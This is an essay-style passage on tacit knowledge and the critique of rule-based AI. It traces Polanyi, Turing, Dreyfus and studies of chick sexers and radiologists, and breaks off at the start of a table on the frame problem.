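# Tacit knowledge, the critique of rule-based AI and what deep learning changed

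## What it means to say that knowledge cannot be written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. The usual example is recognising a face. People can pick out a friend in a crowd, but even a careful description of the friend will fit many strangers. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea, often returned to this example. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described a kit that British police used at the time to build up a suspect's likeness. A witness chose the nearest matches from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The finished picture served only as one clue among others. A witness might also fail to identify a suspect from a real photograph, and then pick him out at an identification parade.

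Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have put into words, formulas or rules. Codification means turning what someone knows into statements that other people or a machine can apply, as when a cook writes down a recipe. Polanyi and later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts rely on knowledge that is hard or impossible to codify, and that programs built from written rules would therefore fall short of them. Programs that learn from examples now do much of what rule-based programs could not. Whether this shows that expert knowledge can be codified depends on what "cannot be written down" means.

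### Four claims

The phrase can carry at least four claims:

1. The expert cannot state the knowledge.
2. An outside observer could state it, but nobody has.
3. Someone can state it, but the statement does not help a learner.
4. No finite set of rules could capture it.

Polanyi's slogan was that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this could mean either that we cannot tell everything at one time or that some of it could never be put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how physicists pass on experimental technique, keeps the ambiguity in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) by defining tacit knowledge to include both what scientists cannot set out and what they simply have not. This definition is convenient for fieldwork but less so for deciding what a machine could do, because the four claims need different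 evidence and one can be true of a skill without the others.

Researchers can test whether experts can state what they know by watching them perform, asking them how they do it, and comparing the two. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment in which Evans and colleagues briefly showed mammograms to radiologists and untrained people. With a quarter of a second per image, the radiologists told abnormal from normal better than chance, and the untrained people did not. The radiologists' discrimination was weak, about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is guessing. When they had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline after a half-second view, they did no better than chance. That last finding is in some doubt, since *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that a quarter of a second can be enough to locate a mass as well as detect it.

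In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms, read as normal at the time, of women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists picked up something even in images with no visible sign of the disease, where they had nothing to point to. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people performed at chance even with no time limit.

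Asking people questions is an imprecise way to find out whether they can state what they know. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people learn to control a system simulated on a computer and then answer written questions about it. Practice improved their control of the system but not their answers. This doesn't establish that their skill couldn't be put into words, because someone who keeps a system steady sees few of its possible states and may do badly on a questionnaire that covers the rest. A fair test has to ask about the cues the person used.

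Even when experts cannot explain a skill, someone else might be able to. The best-known case is sexing day-old chicks. Egg producers want to remove the males at once, and the visible difference is a bead of tissue the size of a pinhead inside the bird's vent. Professionals sort about 960 birds an hour with better than 99 per cent accuracy, and many say that they often have no idea how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

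For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years to circle the part of each picture that mattered. The researchers noticed that a bead there bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females, and he agreed when they sketched it. Their instructions, which fitted on one sheet, were to find the bead between the ends of two large lobes, or just above them, and to classify the chick as male if the bead was round and female if it was pointed or flat. After reading the sheet for about a minute, novices improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent on 18 pictures. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. The picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which shows that the novices had begun to make the professionals' mistakes.

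Nobody became a chick sexer in that minute. The set included many rare and difficult types, and a professional working on paper cannot squeeze the bead to see how it moves. Still, a good part of what trainees had learned from live birds over months and years could be put on a page, and none of the five professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training. Horsey thinks the case is typical, and that skilled recognition relies on separate cues even though it feels like taking in a whole at a glance. The evidence comes from fluent readers, who have the impression that they recognise words whole. When an experimenter asks whether the next word names a flower, they often accept "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing. Radiologists' glimpses may work in a similar way, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict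 the radiologists’ first impression* found that measurements of the whole image partly predict the radiologist's impression of it.

The outside observer can now be a program. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used real tutoring chats in which a primary-school pupil gets a maths problem wrong. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step procedure for replying. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model (a program trained on a very large body of text), 320 of the chats, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and had it describe how the experts think. People who had never tutored maths, roughly 90 to a group, then read one of the two guides and replied to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the experts'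 procedure scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guide matched the experts. The model's guide outperformed the experts' procedure mostly on warmth. It made separate steps of acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, which the experts' procedure listed among many options. The tutors seem to have done these things routinely and given them little weight when they explained themselves.

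A true statement may still be no use to the person who wants to learn. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer towards the lean, along a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α

With gravity included in the formula, a rider moving at 5 metres a second who tips by 5 degrees needs to steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Nobody learns to ride by working this out, and Polanyi concluded that such knowledge is useless to a rider until the rider has it tacitly. Collins replied that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by the formula, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reasonably objects that what a robot can do shows something about the task but nothing about what a human cyclist knows. But anyone building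 a machine cares about the task, and a statement that is useless to a human learner may be enough for a program to perform it.

The claim that stating a skill does not help people learn it has to be tested with a teaching trial, and the result will hold only for one kind of learner and one way of teaching. Berry and Broadbent found that verbal instruction improved people's answers to questions about a system but not their control of it. Control did improve when learners had the same instruction and also talked aloud as they worked, though the chick-sexing sheet worked without this added step.

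The remaining claim is that no finite set of rules could capture the skill. Failed attempts to write the rules cannot prove this, because a later attempt might succeed and refute the claim for that skill. Proving it requires an argument from principle. Cheng (2026) makes such an argument about language models in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a set of human-readable rules described everything a model does, Cheng argues, it would amount to an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists.

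The history of expert systems is weak evidence that knowledge cannot be written as rules, because it covers only the systems people managed to write with the time and methods they had, not the rule sets they might have written. Cheng also argues that in a real skill the best value of each variable depends continuously on all the others, and that separate if-then rules cannot follow this. But a single rule can relate continuous quantities, as the bicycle formula does with three. A trained network on a digital computer is also literally a finite list of numbers and arithmetic instructions, so if it performs the skill, some finite set of rules captures that skill. These objections leave open the narrower claim that no set of rules short enough for people to write, read and check would do so. Polanyi argued from a different fact, that nobody can apply a rule without understanding it, and held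 that this understanding is always tacit.

### Stating a skill and stating how to score it

In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules as symbols and a program reasons with them. A symbolic chick-sexing program would contain a rule such as "if the bead is round, the chick is male", along with rules for finding the bead. If the experts cannot state what they know, and no observer has done it for them, the programmer has no rules to write. This is true whether the knowledge can never be put into rules or nobody has done so yet.

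A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, which training sets by trial and correction. Write x for a picture of a chick, y for the right answer, and f(x) for the answer the network gives. Training changes the values inside f so as to make

L(f(x), y)

small on average over the examples, where L is a formula for how wrong an answer is. People supply the pictures, the right answers and L. They also choose the layout of the network, but they need not put into it anything about what a male chick looks like. They need not even know where on the bird to look: *Facial Chick Sexing* (2024) describes a system that works from photographs of the birds' faces, whereas the trade's own methods use the vent or the wing feathers.

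A system's training target is what its outputs are scored against during training. In the chick example, the target is a label, male or female. For other systems, it may be a person's preference between two answers, a written list of criteria, or a test that a computer runs. Preferences are often applied through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to give any output a single score.

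Stating how to score a skill can be far easier than stating the skill itself. Biederman and Shiffrar report that in the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each bird they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Whoever set those rates didn't need to know anything about beads. Anyone can find out a chick's sex by waiting about a month for the comb to grow, and sexers who disagreed about a bird cut it open on the spot. The chick's sex is a thin target, meaning one that people can score without a skilled practitioner's judgement, and so is the result of a chess game.

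Even here, the scoring could miss mistakes. Sexers could hide possible errors by classing doubtful birds as male, presumably because a cockerel among the birds the hatchery kept would be obvious within weeks, while nobody rechecked the discarded birds.

Good tutoring, like good medical advice, is a thick standard, one that takes a skilled person's judgement to apply. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the replies in their experiment using written criteria adapted from the earlier study, among them usefulness and caring. They found that a reply that simply gave the pupil the answer lost no marks under the definition of usefulness, so they added a sentence saying that a useful reply leads pupils to see the mistake and correct it themselves. Any good tutor knows this, but the researchers had to write it into the scoring. Using these definitions, experienced tutors who marked a sample of the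 replies agreed closely on usefulness (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The criteria also affect what the experiment can show. A novice whose guide recommends encouragement will do well on a scale for caring, and the model that wrote the guide also gave the marks, although the findings held up when other models did the grading.

The question, then, is whether learning from examples has removed the need to state what experts know, or has moved that need from the program's rules to its training target. Whether machines themselves possess tacit knowledge is a separate question, and philosophers remain divided on it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses both Budding, who argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense, and Collins, who denies that deep learning acquires the social understanding on which intelligence depends. Even if we knew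 which of them was right, we would still not know how much people had to write down to train the machine.

If deep learning has removed the need to write knowledge down, systems that learn from raw examples and simple targets should also meet complex standards that nobody has spelled out. If it has moved that need elsewhere, the people who train these systems should end up writing more and more about what good work consists of, and the systems should tend to fail at whatever the written scoring criteria leave out.

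## Polanyi's argument and Turing's reply, 1949 to 1966

On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a discussion on minds and computing machines. Polanyi, who had moved from chemistry to social studies the year before, argued that no machine could represent the mind. His main opponent was Alan Turing, the mathematician who in the 1930s had described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine. A member of the department took rough notes, which Jack Copeland later published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*.

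Polanyi had written a statement for the meeting, which Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, printed for the first time. It opens with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them. Polanyi pointed out that a person who follows the proof can see that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms, and repeat this with the larger set without end. He argued that no fixed set of rules covers this process, so no machine could carry it out. The mathematician Max Newman replied at the meeting that people find the new statements by a definite rule, so a machine could find them too. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits Gödel's theorem sets for machines.

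Later that evening, Turing said that when he adds up a sum on the blackboard he consciously follows a method, while his nerves follow other rules that he is unaware of. Polanyi took this to imply that even our grasp of meaning could eventually be specified, and objected that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

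Polanyi and Turing were partly discussing different things. Wolfe Mays, who was in the room, later commented that Turing was treating the mind as the brain, whereas Polanyi had not said that the parts of the brain were unspecifiable. But Turing's remark about hidden programs doesn't depend on treating the mind as the brain. In his 1950 paper, he gave the example of a program he had put on the Manchester computer, which took up only 1,000 units of storage. Anyone could give it a sixteen-figure number, and it would return another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried.

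The program was a short list of instructions that Turing had written. Someone who studied its replies for years and found no pattern would be wrong to conclude that it followed no rules, and the same is true of someone who studies an expert. The example also counts against trying to copy experts by watching them, because they may follow rules that watching can't reveal.

### From the clues to the whole

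In his papers of 1962 and 1966, Polanyi explained why he thought people could not specify their own skills. In one example, a person looks at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger back and forth. The finger seems to swell as it comes closer, whereas without the paper it seems to stay the same size. Polanyi's explanation was that the paper hides the things at the edge of our view, which normally help to fix how big the finger looks. Signals from the eye muscles and the inner ear also help. We are not looking at any of these clues, and we cannot feel some of them at all.

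Polanyi called our awareness of the finger focal and our awareness of the clues subsidiary. Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. His example was a skier racing down a slope, who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but cannot state the principles by which he keeps his balance.

In this theory, tacit knowing means attending *from* the clues *to* the thing they make up. Someone feeling the way in the dark with a stick at first notices only the jerks against the palm. With practice, the person comes to feel the ground at the far end of the stick. The hand still receives much the same jolts, but the person now attends from them to what they mean. Polanyi thought that something similar happens to medical students over the weeks it takes them to make out true shapes in a lung X-ray, and to scientists when scattered observations fit together as a theory.

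If people use clues while attending to something else, then focusing on the clues should disrupt the performance. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can become unable to continue. If a speaker says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound and feeling the lips move, the word stops meaning anything. Polanyi regarded this as a matter of logic as well as psychology, because nobody can use a clue to attend to something else while attending only to the clue.

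That holds for one person at one moment. A teacher can watch a pianist's fingers throughout a piece, and the pianist can study the fingering one day and play the next. Polanyi agreed that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its parts, can identify some of the acts that make up a skill and may help in training. But he answered that the performer already had the skill before the study, when he could not have said what the acts were. He added that such studies are always incomplete, because a person who has learned every fragment must still find the knack of putting them together.

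The first answer is correct, but it concerns only what the performer can say. The second does not show that a description has to leave the knack out. Polanyi noted that a full set of rules would have to cover both the parts and the relations between them. He objected that such rules would turn every art into a mathematical procedure and so destroy it as art. That would make the rules undesirable, but it does not show that they are impossible to find.

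Polanyi had a better argument about teaching. A teacher can explain words with other words only up to a point, and must eventually point to examples. If a geology teacher holds up a banded rock and says "gneiss", the student has to work out whether the word refers to the colour, the bands, the grain or this particular stone. Further explanation cannot settle this completely, because the student has to understand those words too. A student who gets it right has discovered something the teacher could not say, however thorough the explanation. Polanyi wrote that this was the sense in which he meant that we can know things we cannot tell.

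Polanyi then argued that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since every explicit statement needs someone who can understand and apply it. "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable," he wrote. For example, someone who has never seen a car can learn a driving manual by heart, but must then find the real pedals that match the pictures and get used to carrying out the instructions. By the time they can drive, the text has become part of the skill and they hardly think of it.

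### Why the bicycle formula does not help the rider

The physics behind Polanyi's bicycle rule is simple. When a bicycle leans, gravity pulls it further over. Steering towards the lean sends it round a curve, which tends to tip it back up. For small angles the two effects balance when

gα = v²/r, so r = v²/(gα)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and α is the lean in radians. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 0.05 radians, which is just under 3 degrees, r = 25/(9.8 × 0.05), or about 51 metres. At half the speed it is about 13 metres, because the radius depends on the square of the speed.

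On a bicycle whose wheels touch the ground a metre apart, the rider would have to turn the front wheel by about 1 degree in the faster case and about 4.5 degrees in the slower one. Nobody can judge their lean or set the handlebars that precisely by thinking about it, and there is no time to do so. If the weight of bicycle and rider is centred a metre above the road, an uncorrected lean doubles in less than half a second. The formula also gives only the curve that keeps the lean from growing, and the rider has to steer a little more sharply to come upright again.

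A robot of the kind Collins imagined could do all this. One sensor would measure the lean and another the speed, a program would calculate the radius, and a motor would turn the handlebars slightly further than the radius required. It would repeat these steps many times a second. A programmer with the formula and some engineering could build it without knowing how to ride.

### Learning without being able to say what

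Polanyi believed that psychologists had demonstrated tacit knowing in the laboratory. In work from 1949 and 1951, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. Soon the skin's electrical response changed when one of those syllables appeared, a sign that people expected a shock, but they named the wrong syllable when asked. Lazarus called the effect subception. The psychologist Charles Eriksen disputed the results in 1956, but Polanyi reported that in 1960 Eriksen accepted them as evidence of subception.

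Eriksen conceded less than that in his 1960 paper. Blake (2020), in *Reflections on Eriksen’s seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, quotes the paper's conclusion that there was "no convincing evidence" that people respond to things too faint for them to report. Eriksen was not persuaded that skin responses pick up differences that verbal answers miss. He did accept that people use easily visible cues without knowing it, as when they judge depth.

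Blake groups Lazarus and McCleary's experiment with studies in which people learned a connection from stimuli they could see clearly, and researchers then tested them with weaker ones. If people learned about the shocks this way, the only thing they could not tell was which syllable had just flashed past. That is weaker support for Polanyi than a case in which people learn a connection without ever being able to say what it is.

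Eriksen's own research suggests that the hidden cue may be ordinary. In an experiment by Dixon, people guessed at words flashed too dimly to read. A week later, when they tried to match their old guesses to the list of real words, they did better than chance, as if they had taken in the meanings. Fuhrer and Eriksen found the same result, but their tests with upside-down words suggested that the cue was a feature such as the number of letters.

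Polanyi's theory doesn't need invisible stimuli, because clues that people can see but don't notice support it just as well. He said that he would not have relied so heavily on subception without other evidence. Blake's favourite example, which would have suited Polanyi, is that people are very bad at saying which of their eyes has received an image, yet they correctly judge depth in pictures where the depth depends on which eye sees what. The viewers cannot report the information they are using, but vision scientists can describe both that information and the geometry that turns it into depth.

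### Rules for applying rules

The remaining argument, which most influenced the debate about AI, starts from the fact that a rule does not apply itself. In his 1949 statement, which Blum prints, Polanyi described how attempts in France and Switzerland to bind judges to the strict wording of the law failed, and a body of interpretation grew up around the legal codes. He quoted Kant's explanation that we would need a second rule to determine which cases fall under the first, and applying the second would again take judgement.

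In his 1954 lecture *Rules of Rightness*, Polanyi extended the point to formal logic, where people had worked hardest to leave judgement out. Someone still has to recognise two marks on paper as the same symbol, understand that the axioms assert something, and accept that a series of steps amounts to a proof. Logicians can write rules for these acts too, but the larger system will again depend on acts that its rules do not cover. Polanyi compared the hope of removing all such acts to a Hungarian transport minister's attempt to stop the last carriage of trains from swaying by ordering it removed from every train.

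Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein reached similar conclusions through different arguments. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. In a lecture a few years earlier, he had imagined a poor chess player who memorises every maxim a good player can think of but still plays badly because he doesn't know when to use them.

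Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. He does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Every example he has seen fits what he did, and he can misread any further explanation just as he misread the first. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that can be seen in what people who share a practice do. His problem of what makes one continuation right and another wrong differs from Ryle's problem of how anyone gets started. Dreyfus later used the regress against programs that were meant to understand everyday situations.

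Turing discussed a similar argument in 1950 under the name "informality of behaviour". According to this argument, people cannot be machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if a fault makes both lights come on. Turing agreed that no list of rules would cover everything, but denied that this keeps people from being machines. He distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is one that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to the body, for example that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to a complete set of laws of behaviour.

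This addresses the weak point in Polanyi's 1949 argument. His example of judges shows that written precepts do not settle every decision. To conclude that no machine could do a judge's work, he would have to show that no precise description of any kind could produce the same decisions. A computer also avoids the regress in Ryle's chess example. As Turing describes it, engineers build the control unit to obey instructions in the right order. The unit does not have to decide what an instruction means, so it needs no further instruction to interpret it.

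In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) used this to defend the view that Ryle had attacked. He imagined a little man in the head who looks up a book on how to tie shoes and follows it step by step. This seems absurd because the little man would need another little man to help him read. Fodor replied that the steps break down into smaller ones until they reach operations so elementary that the nervous system simply performs them. He argued that if the best possible simulation of a person tying shoes works through a certain sequence of operations, then the person tacitly knows that sequence, whether or not they can report it.

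Two programs can reach the same result by different steps, so the simulation would have to match more than the result. For instance, it should make the same mistakes as the person it simulates, just as Biederman and Shiffrar's novices began to make the same mistakes as experts after reading the sheet on chick sexing. Even then, a critic of Fodor can say that the match explains how the behaviour comes about but doesn't show what the person knows. This hardly matters to someone who wants to build a machine, because the sequence of operations would be enough.

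*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) rejects an earlier step in Ryle's regress, the assumption that people must consult knowledge before using it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door without consulting it first. If skill works the same way, the regress never begins, and knowing how to ride a bicycle can be knowledge of a fact, that *this* is a way to ride. But the rider may be able to pick out "this" only by doing it. Their view makes skill a kind of factual knowledge without making it any easier to write down.

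Polanyi's answer to the point about computers was that a computing machine functions only together with a mind that uses it and the things in the world to which that mind refers. Without such a mind, its symbols mean nothing. In 1966 Polanyi added that even if a machine copied everything a thinking person outwardly does, we should not credit it with thoughts or feelings. These claims shift the dispute to what a machine's performance amounts to, and they give no reason to expect the performance to be poor.

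### A machine that learns

Turing also proposed a way to avoid writing most of the rules, which was to write a much simpler program, something like the mind of a child, and educate it. He expected that a program able to pass for a person in a written conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He had explored the idea of educating a machine in an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which describes training "unorganized" machines by rewards and punishments and suggests that an infant's cortex is such a machine.

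A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat its last action, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". The experimenter would use judgement to choose between successive designs of child machine, as natural selection does in evolution.

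Turing's proposal exposes a gap in Polanyi's 1949 statement. Polanyi quoted Kant's claim that judgement cannot be taught but must be practised, and inferred that nobody can build a faculty into a machine if nobody can teach it. That follows only if the makers have to supply everything as instructions, but Turing's machine would be able to practise. In Polanyi's own account of the classroom, a pupil discovers from examples what the teacher cannot say, which is close to what Turing wanted from a machine. Polanyi held that the pupil needs intelligence to do this, but he had not shown that a machine could never make the same discovery.

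Turing did not think rewards would be enough. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them given. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem of forty lines, by guessing, and gets a blow for every wrong guess. At five yes-or-no questions per letter, the child would need several thousand questions. So Turing wanted the teacher to have other channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders, and he considered building a complete system of logic into the machine. The teacher would have to recognise the machine's good work and still put a good deal into symbols, but would not have to explain the skill.

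"Cannot be written down" can mean four things, and Polanyi's argument does not establish all of them. It shows that experts cannot state much of what they know, that a correct statement can be useless to a learner, as the bicycle formula is, and that no statement teaches anything to someone who cannot yet apply it. It does not rule out capturing a skill in a finite set of rules, because the regress concerns rules that somebody has to understand, and a computer carries out its instructions without having to interpret them. The argument also leaves open whether an outside observer could state what the expert cannot. Motion studies suggest that observers can state some of it, but Turing's program of 1,000 units shows that they can fail even when the rules are short and someone has already written them.

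## Dreyfus's case against the first AI programs, 1965 to 1979

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, who was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared these forecasts with the results so far. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had supported some of the early programs. He found early success followed by unexpected difficulties in chess, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. A chess program that Simon had helped write, for example, had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

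The first AI programs had some real successes. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. It searched for proofs by trial and error, guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail. Their General Problem Solver compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. They illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent telephones the shop and asks it to bring one.

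Newell and Simon found many of their heuristics by asking people to think aloud as they solved problems. They then wrote a program that used similar rules and compared its steps with what people had said. They assumed that brains and computers are both "general-purpose symbol-manipulating devices". In their 1976 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they developed this into a hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system stores symbols and uses rules to build, copy and change expressions made from them. "Sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind could be generally intelligent if properly organised. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be such a system.

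The hypothesis does not specify where the expressions come from. In the programs of the 1960s, people wrote most of them, so the programs lacked any knowledge their programmers could not state.

### Three human abilities

Dreyfus argued that people solve problems with three abilities that the programs lacked, one of which he called fringe consciousness. A chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then started working through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, which is too few to find the interesting part of the board by checking everything. Dreyfus's answer, which he borrowed from Polanyi, was that cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous,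 although the player is not attending to them.

Dreyfus added that if the player had found the rook by a fast unconscious search, there would be no reason to switch then to slow conscious counting. But there could be a good reason, since a quick, rough process can pick out candidates for a slower, more exact one. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert pointed out that chess programs already worked somewhat like this, with one routine choosing plausible moves and another searching through their consequences.

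Another of the three abilities was telling the essential from the accidental. Dreyfus had good evidence here from the programmers' own account. To help their program plan a proof, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided its twelve logical operations into eight essential ones, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four inessential ones, such as changing "P or Q" to "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential differences, and then filled in the details. This worked, but the programmers had made the division themselves before the program started, and Dreyfus took that division to be the insight the problem required.

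Dreyfus called the remaining ability ambiguity tolerance. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the example of "The box was in the pen," from an imagined story in which little John finds his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a computer with all such facts. Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity as the task requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at a bomb test.

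From these abilities Dreyfus derived a division of intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Yes |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, simple logic | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, recognising varied patterns | No |

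Dreyfus believed that only association and the simple formal area could be programmed. He thought researchers had succeeded in these two areas and wrongly assumed that the same methods would eventually work in the others. He noted that in the non-formal area, people usually learn from examples and do not appeal to rules.

### Four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers remained confident despite their difficulties, and traced their confidence to four assumptions.

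The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches. Dreyfus cited evidence that neurons' firing rates carry information, and that incoming signals add up by degrees before a neuron fires. He also pointed out that even a digital brain might be a network of randomly connected neurons without a list of heuristics. These points remove one reason to expect heuristic programs to succeed, but a machine could still do what a brain does in a different way.

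The psychological assumption is that the mind works through a sequence of rule-governed steps, whether or not the person is aware of them. Newell and Simon's best evidence was the match between their program and a volunteer's transcript, but they listed five exceptions. In one, the volunteer went back to correct an earlier step, which the program could not do. Dreyfus thought researchers excused such failures because they already assumed that thinking consists of discrete steps.

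Dreyfus also attacked the argument that the brain must go through a series of operations because we can calculate what it does that way. A computer can solve equations step by step to calculate the equilibrium a chemical solution will reach, but it doesn't follow that the chemicals solve equations. The objection is sound against a theory of how people think, but it has little bearing on what a program could achieve by working differently.

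The epistemological assumption avoids this objection because it makes no claim about what goes on in people. The assumption is that rules can describe whatever people do in an orderly way, and that a computer can use those rules to do the same. Dreyfus illustrated it with Polanyi's bicycle formula. In terms borrowed from linguistics, the formula describes the rider's competence (what the rider is able to do) but does not explain the rider's performance (what the rider does from moment to moment).

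Dreyfus thought that the success of two sciences made the assumption look safer than it was. One was physics. He accepted that physics can describe any movement of the body, and that a computer could in principle calculate what a person will do by solving the equations for every part of the nervous system. But that computer would be processing facts about chemistry, whereas AI programs were supposed to process facts about chess positions or the meaning of sentences, and the existence of physical laws does not show that there are also laws relating facts of this kind. He suspected that the physical simulation was impossible in practice, citing Hans Bremermann's limit of 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of computer. However, Bremermann was discussing searches that grow exponentially, and Dreyfus did not estimate how much computation simulating a brain would take.

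Linguistics was a better precedent, because Noam Chomsky and his colleagues had found formal rules that separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without describing anyone's vocal cords or brain. Dreyfus agreed that they had succeeded in formalising part of human behaviour. But they had done it by leaving out how people use sentences on particular occasions, which a machine has to handle if it is to talk to people.

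A description of behaviour can be correct without being enough to produce that behaviour. Grandmasters' moves follow the rules of chess, but a program that contains only those rules has no basis for preferring one legal move to another. Similarly, a grammar accepts "The box was in the pen" without indicating whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure.

Dreyfus argued that adding more rules would not be enough. He gave another sentence as an example, "The idea is in the pen", which makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. A program with rules about the sizes of things that fit into pens could not interpret this, because an idea has no size. A listener finds the sentence odd but understands it. Dreyfus thought there were only two ways to handle such cases. The machine could revise its rules after failing and being given the right answer, but then it would always trail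 behind people. Or its programmers could give it rules for breaking the rules, but speakers could break those too and still be understood.

Dreyfus admitted that this was only an impression, since speakers might run out of ways to break rules. He therefore turned to the regress of rules for applying rules, and agreed that it has to stop somewhere for a computer as well as for a person. It stops for a person when the situation makes the meaning plain, and for a computer at data that need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card. So the epistemological assumption can still hold if everything that matters about a situation can be broken down into such data.

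The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and mean the same in any context. Dreyfus objected that people never encounter such facts. Because people have bodies, needs and something they are trying to do, he argued, they find things already connected and already mattering to them. He used the term "background" for the shared skills and understanding that let people see what matters. In the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book, he argued that to know what a chair is, one has to know how bodies bend and get tired, and what people do at tables and desks. Anyone who tried to write this down would also have to explain tables, desks and tiredness.

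The example shows that the description would be very long and that each part would refer to others. It doesn't rule out a description good enough to get a machine through an ordinary day.

### A robot moves a box

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty they called the frame problem. Suppose a robot stores five facts about its surroundings and then pushes a box from room 1 into room 2.

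| Stored fact | After the push |
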